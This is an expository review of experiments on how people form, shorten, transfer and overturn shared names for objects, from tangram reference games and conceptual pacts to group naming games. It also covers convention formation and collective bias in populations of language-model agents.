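Descriptions seem to get shorter partly because listeners respond, and not only because speakers have practised them. The psychologists Krauss and Weinheimer developed an early version of the task. In their first study, in 1964, speakers shortened their descriptions of repeated figures. They first described one figure as an upside-down martini glass in a wire stand and ended up calling it "martini". The 1966 study varied the feedback speakers received. According to Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs, people shortened their descriptions less when they spoke into a tape recorder than when a listener could answer.

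*Characterizing the dynamics of learning in repeated reference games* (Hawkins, Frank and Goodman, 2019), a much larger study, tested the role of feedback on each figure. It analysed 83 pairs who played online with the same 12 tangrams and typed their messages. The director saw one highlighted figure at a time, and after each choice both players saw whether it was right. Every figure came up once in each of six rounds.

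In the first round, matchers chose wrongly on 20 percent of trials in which they sent a message and 23 percent of trials in which they did not. By the last round most pairs made hardly any errors, although the analysis left out eight pairs who kept failing. The students in 1986 made far fewer mistakes, perhaps because they spoke aloud and could move a card again before finishing the round. In the first round 75 percent of matchers sent at least one message, and about half of all their messages contained a question mark. In the last round only 4 percent sent any.

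Directors shortened a description more after the matcher had chosen correctly than after an error. After an error, they did not lengthen their description of the next figure, but they gave relatively more detail when the figure the matcher had got wrong came up again. This suggests that they were keeping track of which descriptions had worked, rather than reacting to failure in a general way, such as by taking more care for a while.

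Hawkins and colleagues found that 57 percent of the words in the final names had appeared in the first description of the same figure. A word that the director initially used for only one figure, such as "rabbit", had roughly a 24 to 31 percent chance of lasting to the end, compared with 3 to 7 percent for a word picked at random from the first description. Directors also tended to drop whole phrases at once, so a description of a person raising their arms like a choir singer could end up as "choir singer".

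Pairs increasingly differed in what they called the same figure. For one figure, several pairs settled on "ghost", "angel" or "flying", while others chose names that hardly anyone else used. Within each pair, the wording changed less and less, as one would expect of a convention. But only one person in each pair described the figures, so the steady wording could have been that person's habit. In a later study, described below, partners swapped roles after every round, and their successive descriptions of a figure still grew more alike.

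### Keeping a name that is more specific than necessary

It is hard to say how much detail a listener needs to identify a tangram. In *Conceptual Pacts and Lexical Choice in Conversation* (1996), Brennan and Clark instead used pictures of everyday objects and changed which ones appeared together. "The shoe" is enough when the set contains only one shoe, but the director needs a more specific name, such as "the loafer", when it contains several.

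Their first experiment tested whether people go back to the simpler name once they no longer need the specific one. Many speakers kept saying "loafer" after the other shoes had gone, although "shoe" would have been enough to identify it. Speakers' choice of name depended on what they had called the object before as well as on the objects in front of them.

The second experiment varied how often pairs had used the specific name. When a simpler name would have done, pairs kept the specific one 61 percent of the time after four uses and 31 percent of the time after one. Hedges fell from 26 percent to 2 percent as pairs repeated the names. Brennan and Clark concluded that a speaker first offers a name tentatively, as one way to think of the object, and that the partner's acceptance turns it into a conceptual pact. A pact can therefore lead people to use a longer name than the situation requires,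 even though descriptions of tangrams get shorter as pairs agree on them.

### Priming, habit or agreement

As partners talk, they increasingly reuse each other's words. Researchers call this entrainment and disagree about what causes it. One explanation is priming, in which saying or hearing a word makes it easier to retrieve soon afterwards. A related explanation is that people prefer words they have used recently or often. Neither requires a speaker to think about what the partner knows. Brennan and Clark argue instead that speakers use "the loafer" because both partners know they have accepted that name.

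Brennan and Clark's first two experiments rule out the idea that people simply choose the shortest sufficient name, but they are weaker evidence that pairs keep a name because they agreed on it rather than out of habit. Using a name four times makes it easier to remember and gives the partner four chances to accept it, so both explanations predict that pairs will keep it more often. The drop in hedges fits agreement better, because a hedge invites the partner to object. However, a speaker who has grown used to a name may also stop hedging without considering the partner.

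In 1997 the psychologist Boaz Keysar made a similar criticism of this whole line of research. He argued that many experiments cannot show whether speakers use something because it is common ground, meaning that both partners know it and know that they share it, or because it comes easily to mind. Later work by Knutsen and Ludovic Le Bigot gave this view some support. People were more likely to reuse their own expressions than their partner's, although both should be common ground after a successful exchange.

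Evidence on feedback suggests that priming is not the whole explanation. Saying "ice skater" primes the word for the director whether or not the matcher picks the right card, yet the matcher's choice affects how the director describes the figure next time. Still, a speaker could learn that a description works without forming any belief about what the pair has agreed on. To separate habit from agreement more directly, researchers have to change the partner while keeping the speaker's experience the same, as Brennan and Clark did in their third experiment.

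*Lexical entrainment without conceptual pacts?* (Bangerter, Mayor and Knutsen, 2020) tested whether pairs still reuse words when they cannot form pacts about particular objects. Pairs did the matching task in French with sets of eight human-like tangrams. Some pairs saw the same eight cards in every round, while others received eight new cards each time. The researchers removed talk about where to place the cards and measured what share of the nouns and verbs in each description was new to the conversation.

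Pairs reused more and more of their vocabulary, whether their cards stayed the same or changed. In the second round of the first experiment, about 21 percent of this vocabulary was new when the cards stayed the same, compared with 57 percent when they changed. The percentage for changed cards kept falling in later rounds. Bangerter and colleagues suggest that pairs with new cards came to see all the figures as people with heads, arms and legs, and could then go straight to describing how a new figure's head differed from the others.

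This vocabulary measure reflects more than entrainment. The list of words a pair has already used can only grow, so new words become scarcer even if the partners don't influence each other. Two strangers describing human figures would also both say "head" and "leg". The results on effort are clearer. With the same cards, 34 of 35 pairs across three experiments used fewer words in the last round with their original partner than in the first. With new cards, 26 of 41 did, and the average fall was statistically reliable in only one of the three experiments. Most of the reliable shortening therefore comes from referring to the same object repeatedly.

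Pairs used to new cards gained some flexibility. In the second experiment, both groups received unfamiliar cards in a sixth round. Pairs who had always used the same cards needed about 36 more words per card than in the previous round, returning to their first-round level. Pairs used to new cards stayed near their previous level, about 14 fewer words per card than in their first round. In the third experiment, pairs used to new cards also coped with a change of matcher without a significant increase in effort, so their advantage probably did not depend on knowing a particular partner's way of speaking.

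### Whether names carry over to new objects

The sixth round suggests that names for a few figures do not help much with others. But an agreement to see one figure as an ice skater might still affect how the partners describe another figure in a similar pose. This should happen if they have agreed on a way of seeing, but not if the name belongs only to that one figure, as a person's name does.

Earlier evidence was mixed. Arthur Markman and Valerie Makin found that pairs who had built a Lego car together extended their names for its pieces to new pieces in a similar model. But Michael Schober and Laura Carstensen found that married couples were no more efficient than strangers at describing familiar or unfamiliar objects, despite years of conversation.

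Ji, Bergey and colleagues (2025), in *Ad hoc conventions generalize to new referents*, tested whether the conventions two people form for some figures carry over to others, using 151 pairs and a collection of more than 1,000 tangrams. Participants first described 20 tangrams on their own, then played an online reference game with ten others, each of which resembled two of the original 20. Five of the ten were the target in every round, and the other five were the target only once. Finally, the partners described the original 20 for each other, without feedback or a chance to ask questions.

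During the game, pairs became faster, more accurate and briefer mainly on the repeated figures. General practice explains little of this improvement, because it would have helped almost as much with figures that first appeared as targets in a late round.

Ji and colleagues tested for carry-over by comparing the partners' descriptions of look-alike figures before and after the game. They used a language model to turn each description into a vector and measured how closely the partners' vectors aligned, with 1 meaning they pointed in exactly the same direction. Similarity rose by about 0.03, and the increase was about the same for figures that most people name similarly and for those that people name in many different ways. After the game, partners also agreed more closely on figures that looked more like those they had discussed.

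Ji and colleagues take this as strong evidence that partners had come to see the figures in more similar ways. The effect is reliable but small, and alignment may not explain all of it. Participants wrote the first descriptions alone and the final ones for a partner who had to pick out the figure, which could by itself have led them to choose more obvious descriptions.

If agreed names caused the increase, it should also have been larger for figures that resembled the repeated ones than for figures that resembled those discussed once. The estimated difference was only 0.01, and the range of plausible values reached zero. A separate statistical test put the probability of a real difference at 94 percent. One discussion may have been enough to influence later descriptions, in which case both groups of figures would show some carry-over.

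These findings are compatible with Bangerter and colleagues' second experiment, in which effort returned to its first-round level. The new cards in that experiment showed randomly selected human-like figures, whereas Ji and colleagues chose figures because they resembled the ones discussed. The two studies also measured different things, and partners may describe a new figure in slightly more similar words but still need a long conversation to be sure they mean the same one.

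## Laboratory experiments on broken agreements and changed partners

In Brennan and Clark's third experiment, twenty directors first worked with a matcher on sets that called for specific names such as "the loafer", and then on sets where "the shoe" was enough. For the later sets, ten directors kept the same matcher, while the other ten got a new one who had not heard the earlier names.

Directors reused the old name 48 percent of the time with their old partner but only 18 percent of the time with a new one. Most of the reuse therefore depended on the partner, since habit alone would have produced the same rate with both. Habit may explain the rest, but directors may also have kept "loafer" because it is an ordinary word that any matcher would understand.

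With a new partner, directors also switched only gradually to plain names, which made up 20 percent of their references in the first round and 55 percent in the fourth. Some directors first tried a longer form of the old name, treating it as a proposal the new matcher had yet to accept.

### How people start again with a stranger

Together with other experiments, these results suggest that people test an old name on a new partner, add detail to it, watch for signs of confusion and then simplify. They often test the name and add detail in the same sentence. The longer version lets the speaker find out whether the partner accepts the name, and gives the partner enough detail to find the object even if they don't.

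The evidence is strongest for elaboration, in which speakers return to fuller descriptions for a new listener. *Idiosyncratic but not opaque* (Boyce, Prystawski and colleagues, 2025) cites three earlier studies that found this. In *Adjusting conceptual pacts in three-party conversation* (2014), speakers used longer and more hesitant expressions when they had to address a newcomer as well as their old partner. In one of that study's two experiments, listeners also stopped expecting the old names once a newcomer had joined, but the other experiment found no sign of this in their eye movements.

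Speakers then use the listener's response to decide how much to say next time, as the directors in Hawkins and colleagues' online games did. Speakers in Brennan and Clark's experiment used plain names more often over four rounds, which fits the last step. No single experiment has followed the same people through all four steps, so the sequence combines results from several.

Speaking at length to a stranger is safe but takes extra effort, much as removing the wall in Cat and Dog is safe but carries a penalty. Alice takes that penalty every time, whereas a speaker can switch to a shorter name once the listener has shown that they understand it.

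### What listeners expect from an old partner

Metzing and Brennan (2003), in *When conceptual pacts are broken*, studied the same problem from the listener's side. Each listener followed instructions from two assistants about unusual objects with no ordinary name. The assistants took turns and left the room between turns, so the listener had no reason to think that either knew the names the other had used. For example, after one assistant and the listener had repeatedly called an object "the shiny cylinder", either assistant might ask for it by that name or by a new one, "the silver pipe".

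When the old partner used a new name for an object, listeners took about 286 milliseconds longer to find it than when the new partner used an equally new name, and they looked at more of the other objects first. Metzing and Brennan concluded that listeners expect a partner to keep using an agreed name unless the partner means something different. If the two have agreed on "the shiny cylinder", then "the silver pipe" sounds like a name for a different object. Listeners have no such expectation of a new partner, who hasn't agreed on a name with them.

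The results for the old name fit this explanation less well. Listeners found "the shiny cylinder" equally quickly whoever said it, although the new speaker could not have known the name.

Dale Barr and Boaz Keysar had found something similar a year earlier, according to *Referential precedents in spoken language comprehension* (Kronmüller and Barr, 2015). Listeners found an object about 1.5 seconds sooner if they had already heard a name for it, and it made almost no difference whether they had heard the name from the current speaker. In another of Barr and Keysar's experiments, listeners got used to the names "sportscar" and "carnation" and then heard the word "car". They tended to look at the flower, expecting "carnation", and this was not reliably weaker when the speaker was new.

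To test whether these studies really disagreed, Kronmüller and Barr combined the eye-tracking data from ten experiments. They measured from moment to moment how much more likely listeners were to be looking at the right object than at any other, and found three effects. The table counts time from when the speaker begins to say the name.

| Effect | Timing | Experiments that had reported it |
|---|---|---|
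| An old name helps more than a new one or none, whoever speaks | Reliable from 400 milliseconds, and keeps growing | 8 of 8 |
| An old name helps more when the original speaker uses it | Peaks at 450 milliseconds and fades by 700 | 5 of 10 |
| A new name causes less trouble when a different speaker uses it | Reliable from 800 milliseconds, and lasts | 5 of 7 |

The two effects that depend on the speaker are small, which helps explain why individual experiments often missed them. The first also disappears so quickly that researchers can miss it if they record only when listeners settle on an object.

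Kronmüller and Barr then estimated how much of the overall benefit of an old name depends on who is speaking:

$$\text{partner-specificity} = \frac{2X_{\text{same}}}{X_{\text{same}} + X_{\text{diff}}} - 1.$$

$X_{\text{same}}$ is the advantage of an old name over a new one when the original speaker is talking, and $X_{\text{diff}}$ is the same advantage with a different speaker. If the advantage is 30 points with the original speaker and 10 with a different one, the index is $60/40 - 1 = 0.5$. The index is 0 if the speaker makes no difference and 1 if the advantage disappears with a different speaker.

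The index averaged 0.55, ranging from 0.44 to 0.67 as listeners heard and interpreted the name. About 45 percent of the average effect therefore occurs whoever is speaking. Kronmüller and Barr describe this general share as at least as large as the partner-specific share, which slightly overstates their estimate. Even 45 percent is too large to fit any theory in which listeners rely only on what they have agreed with a particular person.

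### One process or two

Researchers disagree about when listeners take the speaker's identity into account. On one view, listeners combine everything they know, including who is speaking, as soon as they have the information. On the original two-stage view, they first interpret the words without considering the speaker. Listeners who know an object as "the shiny cylinder" and hear "the silver pipe" therefore look away from it at first, whoever is talking. If the speaker is new, they then reason that this person could not have known the earlier name, and correct themselves.

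Kronmüller and Barr tested the second view in 2007 by giving some listeners a string of digits to remember. The advantage for new speakers appeared after about 900 milliseconds in listeners without this task, but only after 2,400 milliseconds in those with it. The general preference for old names appeared equally early in both cases. Working out what a stranger knows thus seems to take effort, and busy people may treat a stranger for longer as if he shared their history.

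Supporters of the single-process view objected that these listeners had heard recordings, so they could not have reached an agreement with the speaker. Sarah Brown-Schmidt found the early advantage for the original speaker in live conversation, but not when other people listened to edited recordings of those conversations. Brennan and Hanna reanalysed data from Metzing and Brennan's live experiment and found the advantage for new speakers between 600 and 900 milliseconds, earlier than in the recorded studies.

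In reply, Kronmüller and Barr point out that even in that reanalysis, an effect that did not depend on the speaker appeared first, between 300 and 600 milliseconds. Some experiments with recorded speech have also found speaker effects that experiments with live speech did not. But Kronmüller and Barr accept that the existing experiments cannot settle the question, because nearly all of them compare old names with new ones and leave out objects that nobody has named before. The early difference could arise entirely because old names help listeners, without new names hindering them. In that case, listeners might consider the speaker as soon as they begin to make sense of the new name.

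The meta-analysis also fits neither view well. The early advantage for the original speaker contradicts the claim that listeners ignore the speaker at first. But if listeners simply added the speaker to their other evidence, the advantage should not have faded later. Kronmüller and Guerra (2020), in *Processing Speaker-Specific Information in Two Stages During the Interpretation of Referential Precedents*, therefore propose that the speaker affects interpretation in two stages. At first, a familiar voice reminds the listener of the object that went with the name, without any reasoning about what the speaker knows. The listener does that reasoning later, if the meaning is still unclear.

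In one experiment, 56 students heard recorded instructions such as "click on the bat" while looking at a flying bat and a baseball bat. The table shows how often they chose the animal.

| Earlier use of "the bat" for the animal | Chose the animal |
|---|---|
| By the same speaker | 82.1% |
| By a different speaker | 72.8% |
| None | 54.3% |

The students' eye movements favoured the animal more strongly with the same speaker from about 350 milliseconds. This advantage shrank at about 550 milliseconds and returned at about 700, as the extended account predicts. The evidence for this timing is weak, though, because Kronmüller and Guerra chose which stretch of time to analyse partly so that the curve would show the predicted shape clearly, and even then the result was only moderately strong.

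The choices themselves are more informative. The researchers had told the students that neither speaker knew the other's names, so a different speaker could equally well have meant either bat, but the students still leaned towards the animal. This is a mild form of over-coordination, which means relying on a convention that the partner does not share, and it suggests that people distinguish only partly between old and new partners.

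Listeners also adjust quickly to a partner who doesn't keep to agreed names. In an experiment by Matthews and colleagues, children between three and five often protested aloud at a new name, even from a new partner. They were more confused when the original partner changed the name, but this difference shrank after the first trial. Brennan and Hanna saw a similar decline in adults. A speaker who keeps changing names seems to lose the benefit of being a familiar partner, because the listener no longer expects consistency.

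### When the task changes but the partner does not

Old partners can also change a name without causing confusion if there is an obvious reason for the change. In *The Flexibility of Conceptual Pacts*, Ibarra and Tanenhaus (2016) had nine pairs build model animals from abstract pieces, with a barrier hiding each partner's work from the other. In the first phase, the partners picked out the pieces they would need without knowing what they would build, and one pair called a piece "the wrench". In the second phase, the partners received an unfinished animal body and began to attach the pieces. The same pair now called the wrench "the leg", and neither partner commented on the change.

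Pairs changed names more often in the building phase than in the first phase, and more of the changes were abrupt. On 16 trials, a piece renamed in this way turned out not to fit, and each time the partners went back to the name from the first phase. They had evidently set the earlier agreement aside while a different way of seeing the piece was more useful, rather than forgetting or rejecting it.

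In Ibarra and Tanenhaus's experiment, the listener could follow the change of name because he was also building an animal that needed legs. In Metzing and Brennan's experiment, nothing about the task explained why the speaker started calling a cylinder a pipe. However, Ibarra and Tanenhaus probably overestimate how often speakers changed names without discussion, because they counted a new name as negotiated only if it had already come up in a phrase such as "looks like a leg".

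Their second experiment changed the objects on display instead of the goal. Fifteen pairs worked on a sliding-tile puzzle with pictures of animals, some shown as tangrams and others as clear drawings. A few tiles stayed covered until somebody moved them, so a pair might call a tangram "the camel" for several turns and then uncover a drawing of a camel, or the other way round.

Speakers added a distinguishing description to 19.6 percent of their references before the rival image appeared and to 53.2 percent afterwards. For the clear drawings, the rate rose from 6.7 to 35.8 percent, even though the partners could have kept "the camel" for the drawing and found another name for the tangram. How often they had already used the plain name made no reliable difference.

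Repetition may make pairs keep a name that is more specific than necessary, but not one that no longer works. This could explain the apparent conflict between this result and Brennan and Clark's second experiment, in which repetition made pairs more likely to keep a specific name. "The loafer" still identifies the right object after the other shoes have gone, so keeping it does little harm, whereas "the camel" becomes ambiguous once a second camel appears. Fifteen pairs are also too few to rule out a modest effect of repetition, and a speaker who adds a word to "camel" still keeps most of the old name.

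### How much an outsider understands

Speakers who elaborate for a stranger assume the stranger won't understand the short name. Boyce and colleagues at Stanford tested how well this assumption holds. They took typed conversations from earlier games in which groups of two or six people had described the same 12 tangrams over six rounds. Sixty people who had not played read individual exchanges from the first and last rounds and tried to pick the right figure.

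They chose correctly 62 percent of the time, compared with 8.3 percent for guessing. Agents that invented their codes separately do no better on average than chance, but a name such as "the ice skater" still depends on the ordinary English meaning of the words and on what the figure looks like, so an outsider can often see why the pair chose it.

The outsiders still did worse than the original matchers, choosing wrongly almost four times in ten. They made these errors even though they saw the whole exchange, including any questions from the matchers, and learned after each choice whether they had been right. A newcomer to a conversation might not get that help. Speakers are right to elaborate if a mistake matters much more than a few extra words.

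Outsiders found names from the last round only slightly harder than descriptions from the first, and in this first test the difference could have been due to chance. In a second test, with 60 more people and a wider range of games, the difference was clearer but still modest. Which figure was being described mattered more than the round or the type of game. In both tests, the less a description resembled what other groups had said, the more trouble outsiders had with it.

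In a third test, Boyce and colleagues chose ten games whose players had settled on short, unusual names and understood them well. Each of 196 people read all 72 exchanges from one of these games, in the original order or shuffled. Reading them in order roughly doubled the odds of a correct choice. The original players' odds were about four times those of people who read in order, although the original players may also have tried harder.

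A person who has watched a convention develop is thus somewhere between a partner and a stranger. Reading the descriptions in order lets them see how a long description became a short name, but they can't ask about an unclear description or steer the speaker towards a name that makes more sense to them.

### Merging two groups with different names

A newcomer may also arrive with their own names for things. Weber and Camerer (2003), in *Cultural Conflict and Merger Failure*, created this situation to study why company mergers disappoint. They gave pairs of students the same 16 photographs of offices. In each round, one student, the "manager", described eight of the photographs so that the other, the "employee", could pick them out in the right order. The faster they finished, the more both earned.

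The students took turns as manager over 20 rounds, and the average time fell from 249 seconds to 48. One pair first described a picture by its three people, their clothes and the charts on their computers, and ended up calling it "PowerPoint". Other pairs called the same picture "Woman sitting, smiling" or "Guy hunching". Another pair named a picture "Uday Rao" because someone in it looked like a professor of that name, which meant nothing to the newcomer who later joined them.

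Weber and Camerer then merged pairs in 11 sessions. The manager from one pair kept his own employee, gained the other pair's employee, and described the pictures to both at once for 10 more rounds.

| Stage | Average time in seconds |
|---|---|
| First round | 249 |
| Last round before the merger | 48 |
| First round after the merger | 130 |
| Rounds 1 to 5 after the merger | 111 |
| Rounds 6 to 10 after the merger | 61 |

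The group had still not returned to its earlier speed after ten rounds. In five control sessions, groups of three that started together learned as quickly as pairs, so group size does not explain the delay. The merger also slowed the employee who already knew the manager's names for the pictures, because that employee had to wait while the manager explained pictures to the newcomer. In the first round after the merger, the new employee took 146 seconds and the familiar one took 114. By the fourth round, both took about 80.

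But the merged groups were still much faster than beginners, so the conflicting names undid only part of what the groups had learned. The new employee knew the photographs well, even if he had different names for them, and some of the manager's names probably made sense to him anyway.

The students underestimated this slowdown. Weber and Camerer asked them to forecast the merged group's average time over the ten rounds and offered money for accuracy. The students didn't yet know who would be in the group, but they knew both pairs' earlier times. Their forecasts averaged 69 seconds, and the actual average was 86. Of the 43 forecasts, 33 were too low.

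Some managers and new employees became irritated with each other. In one session, the manager's pair had called a picture "coffee mugs", and the newcomer's pair had called it "cupboard in back". After almost a minute, the newcomer had found a likely picture and asked whether it had a cupboard in the back. It did, but the manager answered: "I don't know, just look for the coffee mugs!" The newcomer was checking whether her name for the picture applied, and a yes would have connected the two names.

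The students also rated each other's ability at the task on a nine-point scale. Employees who had moved to a new manager gave their former partner an average of 6.7 and the new manager 4.8. Employees who had stayed with their manager gave that manager 7.3 and the newcomer 6.2. Managers also rated their familiar employee higher than the new one (6.4 to 5.5), but that difference could be due to chance.

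These judgements were probably unfair. The new managers came from the same pool of students as the former partners, so there is no reason to think they were worse at describing pictures. The managers and the employees who had stayed said that the newcomer's task was harder, yet they tended to rate the newcomer's ability lower. Weber and Camerer conclude that people blamed each other's competence for a problem caused largely by the difference in names. The experiment had only 11 mergers, so the size of this bias is uncertain, but the result suggests that people can notice a failure to coordinate and still misjudge its cause.

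A couple of participants asked for a few minutes to talk before the merged rounds began. A management consultant suggested another remedy to Weber and Camerer, starting the merged group on a task for which neither side has habits. The two researchers proposed testing such remedies in later experiments.

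## Group experiments: how shared names spread, drift and are overturned

After two people agree to call a tangram "the ice skater", either of them may need to describe it to someone else. They then have to judge whether the name is a habit of their first partner or what most people would say. If they assume it is only that partner's habit, they have to explain the figure again to everyone they meet, but treating it as common usage will sometimes confuse a stranger. How fast a name spreads through a group depends partly on how its members make this judgement.

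### Beliefs about one partner and about people in general

Hawkins, Franke and colleagues (2021), in *From partners to populations*, treat the judgement as a problem of learning from evidence. A speaker in their model holds beliefs about what words mean to the current partner, and also about how meanings vary among people in general. Each conversation updates both:

$$P(\phi_k, \Theta \mid D_k) \propto P(D_k \mid \phi_k)\, P(\phi_k \mid \Theta)\, P(\Theta).$$

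Here $\phi_k$ is the set of word meanings that partner $k$ uses, $\Theta$ describes how such sets are distributed in the community, and $D_k$ is the record of what partner $k$ has said and chosen. The left side is the probability of a particular $\phi_k$ and $\Theta$ after the conversation, which is proportional to how well those meanings explain the partner's behaviour, multiplied by how common they would be in such a community and by how plausible that community seemed beforehand.

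As a simplified case, suppose a speaker does not know how many people would understand "the kite" as the name of a certain figure, and considers every proportion from none to all equally likely. She then expects her first partner to understand the name with probability 1/2. If he does, her estimate for the second partner rises to 2/3, and if the second also does, her estimate for a third rises to 3/4.

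Suppose the third partner hears "the kite" and picks the wrong figure, and that this mistake is nine times as likely if he does not share the name as if he does. The odds that he shares it fall from 3 to 1 in favour to 3 to 1 against, or from 75 to 25 percent. Her expectation that a fourth person shares it falls much less, from 75 to 65 percent. It would be 4/5 if she knew the third partner shared the name and 3/5 if she knew he did not, so it is now $0.25 \times 0.8 + 0.75 \times 0.6 = 0.65$.

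Statisticians call this partial pooling. Under complete pooling, a speaker keeps one set of meanings for everybody. After two long, successful games she would be almost certain that the third partner shares the name, and his mistake would barely distinguish him from the others. Under no pooling, she keeps a separate record for each partner, so she gives the third the same 1/2 chance of sharing the name as she gave the first.

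In the model, first descriptions are also long because the speaker weighs the chance of being understood against the number of words. Suppose each of two words has a 55 percent chance of meaning the right object to the partner and otherwise means the wrong one. Either word alone misleads him 45 percent of the time. Using both misleads him only if both point to the wrong object, which happens about 20 percent of the time. In about half of cases the words conflict and he learns nothing, but this is treated in the model as less harmful than a false belief. After the partner has chosen correctly a few times, the speaker can trust one word and drop the other.

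### A test in groups of four

Hawkins and colleagues tested the model with 92 people recruited online, in 23 groups of four. Each person played a typed tangram game with the other three members in turn. The same four figures came up four times with each partner, and the players swapped roles after every round. They saw whether each choice was right, and a coloured icon identified the current partner to make changes of partner obvious.

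The table compares the results with simulations of the three kinds of speaker.

| | No pooling | Complete pooling | Partial pooling | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Description length at a change of partner | Rises | Does not rise | Rises | Rose |
| First descriptions for later partners | As long as before | Shorter | Shorter | Shorter |
| Shared words between members not currently paired | Stay near chance | Increase | Increase | Increased |

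People shortened their descriptions with each partner and lengthened them again at both changes of partner. On the researchers' logarithmic scale, the estimated rise at a change was a little more than twice the average fall from one round to the next. According to an earlier report on the same experiment, *Generalizing meanings from partners to populations* (Hawkins, Goodman and colleagues, 2020), listeners also made more errors just after a change, though their initial accuracy improved with each new partner.

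The researchers measured shared wording by checking whether two people's descriptions of a figure had at least one content word in common. Complete pooling and partial pooling both predict that this overlap will grow across the group, but their predictions differ for overlap within pairs. In the simulations, agents that pooled completely carried their first partner's names into the second game, and agreement within pairs dropped from 99 to 85 percent, whereas people showed no reliable drop.

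Practice could explain part of the shortening, since people may get better at describing tangrams, but it would not explain why members of the same group came to use the same words while different groups settled on different ones. However, the speaker's third partner had already played with both of her earlier partners and could have picked up her name for a figure from one of them. The experiment is therefore good evidence that names spread through a small group whose members keep track of their partners, but weaker evidence about what those members would say to an outsider.

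### How names change as they spread

In 1994 Garrod and Doherty studied how groups establish linguistic conventions by having people interact with a succession of identifiable partners. Fay and colleagues used a similar arrangement in 2010 with drawings, in a game like Pictionary. Each member of an eight-person group played repeatedly with one other member before moving on to the next. According to Hawkins and colleagues, people went back to fuller drawings the first few times they changed partners, much as speakers give fuller descriptions to a new listener. With later partners, their first drawings were closer to the simplified ones they had settled on before. The experiment had only four groups, so the size of this effect is uncertain.

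In the simplest form of convention drift, a sketch or description loses detail as it passes from one pair to the next. Repetition alone does not seem to cause this loss. Hupet and Chantraine asked people to repeatedly describe the same objects for an imagined partner who would see the descriptions later. The descriptions did not get shorter, and some got longer.

Meanings can also change depending on which distinctions people need. In another of Hawkins and colleagues' experiments, 127 pairs had 16 invented words, such as "niwa", for eight objects. Some pairs often had to tell apart two near-identical objects, such as a lighter and a darker blue square. Others never saw such objects together, so one word could cover both. These pairs used fewer different words as the game went on, while the pairs who needed finer distinctions used roughly the same number throughout. In simulations of the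 same task, 79 percent of words ended up naming a single object when fine distinctions mattered, compared with 9 percent when they did not.

In the model, beliefs can follow such changes because older evidence carries less weight. In these simulations, each trial counted 0.8 times as much as the next, so a misunderstanding ten trials back had about a tenth of the weight of the latest exchange. This weighting also prevents an early mistake from blocking agreement later.

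Hawkins and colleagues expect a name to outlast the pair that coined it only if many pairs need the same distinction. Most people don't name the individual trees in their garden, but a few famous trees, such as the sequoia General Sherman, have names. The researchers' own experiments were too short to test this. The groups of four stopped after each person had had three partners, which was too early to show whether a name keeps changing once everyone uses it.

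### Anonymous partners and committed minorities

Centola and Baronchelli (2015) asked larger groups to coordinate on names for unfamiliar faces. In each round, the program paired each participant with a random neighbour in a network, without revealing who the neighbour was or how many neighbours the participant had. Participants therefore lacked the information they needed to form partner-specific agreements. Some later said they had guessed at some point that their partner had changed. Complete pooling of experience across partners is sensible here, because people cannot keep separate records for partners they cannot tell apart.

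A single name took over when anyone in the population could meet anyone else. Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) note in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* that this did not happen when participants played only with their nearest neighbours along a line, or with four fixed neighbours in a random network. Mathematical models of the game suggest that this is because neighbours quickly agree among themselves, which leaves patches with different names. In these models, the patches merge only slowly on a line.

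Once a group has settled on a name, nobody gains by being the only one to switch. A committed minority, meaning people who use a rival name in every round regardless of what others use, can still overturn the convention if others meet the rival name often enough that it becomes the better guess of what a partner will say. In a 2018 experiment with human groups, Centola, Becker and colleagues found that the minority had to make up about 25 percent of the group to do this.

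The figure of a quarter applies to a game in which people gain by matching whomever they meet. Theoretical models put the threshold between 10 and 40 percent, depending on their assumptions. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, cite estimates of 30 to 40 percent for gender conventions in corporate leadership, and reports of linguistic and social change that started with as little as 0.3 percent of a population. According to *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026), Andreoni and colleagues showed in 2021 that measurable features of a group predict its tipping point. A campaigner or an attacker therefore could not rely on a quarter being enough in other kinds of groups.

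### Naming games between language models

Flint Ashery and colleagues ran the same kind of game with populations of language-model agents. Each population usually had 24 copies of one model. In every interaction, two random copies each chose one of ten letters, gaining 100 points if they matched and losing 50 if they did not. Each agent saw a record of its last five interactions. Its instructions described a game between Player 1 and Player 2 and did not mention a population.

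Populations of agents settled on a shared letter with each of the four models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three versions of Llama. All but those using the oldest Llama did so within 15 population rounds, where one round is roughly as many interactions as there are agents. Populations of 200 agents also reached agreement.

The letters did not win equally often, although the payoffs favoured none of them. Some of the imbalance came from individual agents' existing preferences. But bias also appeared in populations whose agents had none at the start, which Flint Ashery and colleagues call collective bias. They traced it in Llama 3.1 with only two letters, Q and M. Agents chose M 50.8 percent of the time in their first interaction and 48.7 percent in their second, neither reliably different from half. In the third, the share rose to 56.3 percent.

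The agents reacted differently to mirror-image histories, even though the two letters are interchangeable in the game. An agent that had played M against Q, and then Q against M, chose M next 85 percent of the time. With the letters exchanged, it chose Q only 45 percent of the time. Small differences like this make one letter succeed slightly more often, and each success makes agents more likely to repeat it.

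Collective bias is different from agreement between partners. The agents in these games cannot form conceptual pacts with particular partners, because every partner appears in their record as "Player 2", so they have to pool their experience across all partners. The results can show which conventions a population tends to reach, but not whether a language model would keep separate agreements with separate partners if it could tell them apart.

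The share of committed agents needed to overturn a convention varied widely between models. In a population of Llama 3 agents, 2 percent (one agent in 48) was enough to overturn the letter that the model disfavoured. In a Llama 2 population, it took 67 percent. Llama 3.1 populations sometimes abandoned the disfavoured letter without any committed agents. The Llama 3 figures come from a larger population with a shorter memory, so the set-up may explain part of the difference between models.

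### Did the models already know the answer?

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, raised two objections. The first is that convergence is trivial because the game's update rule keeps the last successful name, which makes later matches on it more likely. The second and more serious is that the models' training data may have included descriptions of such games. Barrie and Törnberg showed the instructions to 14 models, ten times each, and asked what they recognised. Most identified a coordination game and said that the best move after a success is to repeat it. Fewer correctly predicted how the whole game would end.

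Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) answered the data leakage criticism in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*. They asked the models whether they were playing with one player or a population, and every response was one player. Sticking with the first name that succeeds is ideal for a fixed pair, but it can block agreement in a population because different pairs start with different names. They also argued that an agent following a remembered script would keep an established name, so a committed minority should fail to overturn it.

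Each side is right about a different result. An agent does not need to understand the population to repeat what succeeds and switch after failures, and a much simpler program that does something similar also reaches consensus, so convergence alone is little evidence of anything special about language models. But knowledge of coordination games does not explain why M beats Q, or why different models favour different options.

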